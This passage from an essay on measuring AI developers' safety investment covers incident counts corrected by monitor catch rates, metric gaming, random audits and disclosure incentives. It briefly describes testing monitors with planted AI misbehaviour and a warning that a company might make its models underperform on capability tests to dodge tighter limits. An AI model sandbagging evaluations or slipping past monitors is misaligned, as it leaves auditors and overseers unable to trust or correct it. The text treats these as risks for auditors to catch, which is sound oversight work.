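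Suppose a developer's systems make 200 such attempts a year and its monitors catch half, so it reports 100 incidents. The next year, its improved monitors catch 90 percent of another 200 attempts, so it reports 180. Its record looks 80 percent worse, although its systems behave the same and its oversight is much better.

A second measure can correct incident counts for changes in detection. Chan and colleagues also propose experiments in which researchers instruct an AI system to misbehave in a test environment and record how often the monitors notice. Suppose the monitors catch 50 percent of planted attempts in the first year and 90 percent in the second, while recorded incidents rise from 100 to 180. Dividing each year's incidents by the catch rate gives an estimated total of 200 in both years. This works only if planted attempts are as hard to catch as real ones, so a developer could inflate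 its catch rate by planting easy ones.

Developers can also influence tests of the models themselves. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might deliberately make its models underperform on a capability test where a high score would trigger tighter limits. It expects auditors to be able to detect this, partly by training the model further on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

In the project's view, input measures and forecasts of risk have different strengths. Auditors can verify the share of compute a developer devotes to safety, and an official bribed to overlook a violation is relatively easy to catch because the rule is clear. But a compute rule gives a developer no credit for withdrawing a model that has misbehaved, or for choosing a safer design that costs ten times as much to run. A limit on risk would reward both, but if it covered only near-term risk, it might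 give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research. A minimum share of compute could support that research directly.

These weaknesses differ enough that each kind of measure can be used to check the other. If a developer's safety spending doubles and its monitors still miss half of the planted attempts, someone should ask what the extra spending achieved. If its incident count falls after it has cut its monitoring team, the fall isn't good evidence of improved safety, because the smaller team may be missing more incidents.

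### Fixed formulas and surprise checks

A published formula that stays the same lets outsiders compare companies and years, but it also lets companies tailor their figures to it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that disclosing a metric can make it easier to game, but argues that people who study an AI system without knowing its metrics will understand it poorly. Similarly, if the maker of a safety ranking keeps its formula secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company rose because it did more on safety or because the weights changed.

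A measure is also easier to game if the developer can choose the formula after seeing the data. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR published the range, but a developer calculating its own safety share would be free to publish only the figure that suited it.

Manheim describes several ways to keep companies partly uncertain about how they will be judged while still treating them fairly. Evaluators could announce a list of measures in advance and decide afterwards which to drop or give less weight, preferably by leaving that decision to a third party with no stake in the outcome. A company that distorted one measure would then risk wasting the effort. Evaluators could also set the weights at random, using a procedure published beforehand, though random weights may not reflect which measures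 matter most. Secret measures, like exam questions, work best the first time they are used, because people gradually work out what is being tested.

Safety investment is probably best measured with fixed definitions, a fixed formula and unpredictable checks. A developer would know what counts as a safety researcher, but not which jobs, teams or dates the auditor would examine. If the auditor waited until the year ended and then picked one of its days at random, moving staff onto safety teams for a week would have only about a 2 percent chance of affecting the count. The developer would then gain more from keeping accurate records than from preparing for an inspection.

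The formula will eventually need to change as AI agents do more of the research and new kinds of safety work appear. Changing it on a set schedule and restating past figures would keep the figures largely comparable over time. Before each change, the evaluators could try what Manheim calls pre-gaming, in which people imagine how they would exploit a proposed measure. Safety researchers with some experience of budgeting would probably find the loopholes quickly.

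### Three objections from developers

Some developers build safety into every team instead of having a large safety department, and they may look worse under these rules. This is a fair complaint about counts based on team names, which record a safety researcher's move to a product team as a cut in safety staff.

Counting time instead of teams largely solves this problem, but it could overstate safety work. If all 5,500 employees reported spending 5 percent of their time on safety, the developer could claim 275 full-time equivalents, more than twice the size of its actual research team. The survey should therefore separate safety research from routine precautions such as reviewing code. A developer that claims to have integrated safety could also publish examples of product launches that its embedded researchers delayed or changed.

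Developers may also object that honesty attracts more criticism than silence. After METR published its findings, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) named the company in its headline. A competitor could have been accelerating just as fast, but METR had not examined its data in the same depth, so there was nothing comparable to report. A developer's communications staff could reasonably conclude that keeping outsiders away is safer.

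Disclosure also has rewards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes Anthropic's first place partly to its relatively strong transparency. It is hard to know whether such praise makes up for bad headlines, and the answer may depend on whether customers read the index or the news.

Outsiders can encourage developers to publish their figures by drawing conclusions from silence. Suppose five developers devote 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent of their researchers to safety, and outsiders assume that each silent developer has the average share of all the silent ones. If all five are silent, outsiders assume 6 percent, so the two highest gain by publishing. The average of the rest is 4 percent, so the developer with 6 percent has a reason to publish too. That lowers the average to 3 percent, so the developer with 4 percent also publishes, and only the lowest stays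 silent. Real developers have other reasons for secrecy, and the argument assumes that outsiders can trust the published figures. Still, an index that treats "not disclosed" as neutral removes this pressure to publish.

It would also help if developers published their figures simultaneously. Fist and colleagues want policies that don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies, and suggest that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum help restore disclosure norms. If five developers released the same table on the same day, journalists could compare the developers instead of writing about the only one that had published.

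METR has already produced a report covering several companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the agreements gave the companies no right to approve the industry-level publication. A company that disliked the findings therefore could not block the report for everyone.

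The remaining objection is that reporting takes time away from safety work, but the simpler measures take little time. If all 1,375 of the example developer's researchers spent 15 minutes on a survey every quarter, it would take 1,375 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Chan and colleagues point out that personnel departments already record staff numbers and that companies probably track compute meticulously to control costs. Accountants and human resources staff could do most of the reporting.

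A thorough audit takes more staff time. Even if each of METR's 15 or so interviews at Anthropic lasted two hours, they would have taken only about 30 hours of employees' time, but people also had to find the data, explain them and decide what to redact. Those people may well be the senior researchers a safety team can least spare. Doing a deep audit every year or two, with light reporting in between, would limit the burden. Smaller developers could report only the basic lines, since setting up a system takes proportionally more of their staff's time.

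### What outsiders can do without permission

Outsiders who count safety staff can already follow several of the rules, such as publishing the job titles included, the denominator and the date. Olson's estimate would be much more useful with a list of the roles it counted, because someone else could then repeat the count a year later. Chan and colleagues consider researcher headcount a feasible starting point for third parties, since sites such as LinkedIn show some staff numbers and hiring trends. Someone who checked the same public profiles every month could calculate averages and net changes, but would miss people who have no profile or describe their jobs vaguely.

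Paper counts are easier to audit because the papers are public. Reporting papers and blog posts separately would make comparisons like the one in *How much of AI labs research is safety* easier to interpret. When researchers change a classifier or discover a missing blog, they can recount the earlier years and publish both the old and new results.

Outsiders tracking grants can record money pledged, awarded and paid in separate columns, and leave a cell blank where the funder has published no figure. They can also ask recipients how much they have received.

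Estimates of compute are rougher. Outsiders can use public information to estimate how a company divides its spending, but spending is an imperfect measure of the amount of computing done. Epoch AI notes that experiments may perform fewer calculations per dollar than a final training run because they use the chips less efficiently. Outsiders should therefore state whether they are estimating money or calculations. They also can't reliably separate safety experiments from other research, because public accounts of total spending don't identify them.

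Checking job logs and running representative staff surveys still require the developer's cooperation. An outside group could instead survey former employees whose exit agreements allow them to answer. Their answers would help identify teams whose work had changed. But people who left in frustration might be more likely to reply than people who left for a better salary, so the results would be a poor estimate of how current staff spend their time.
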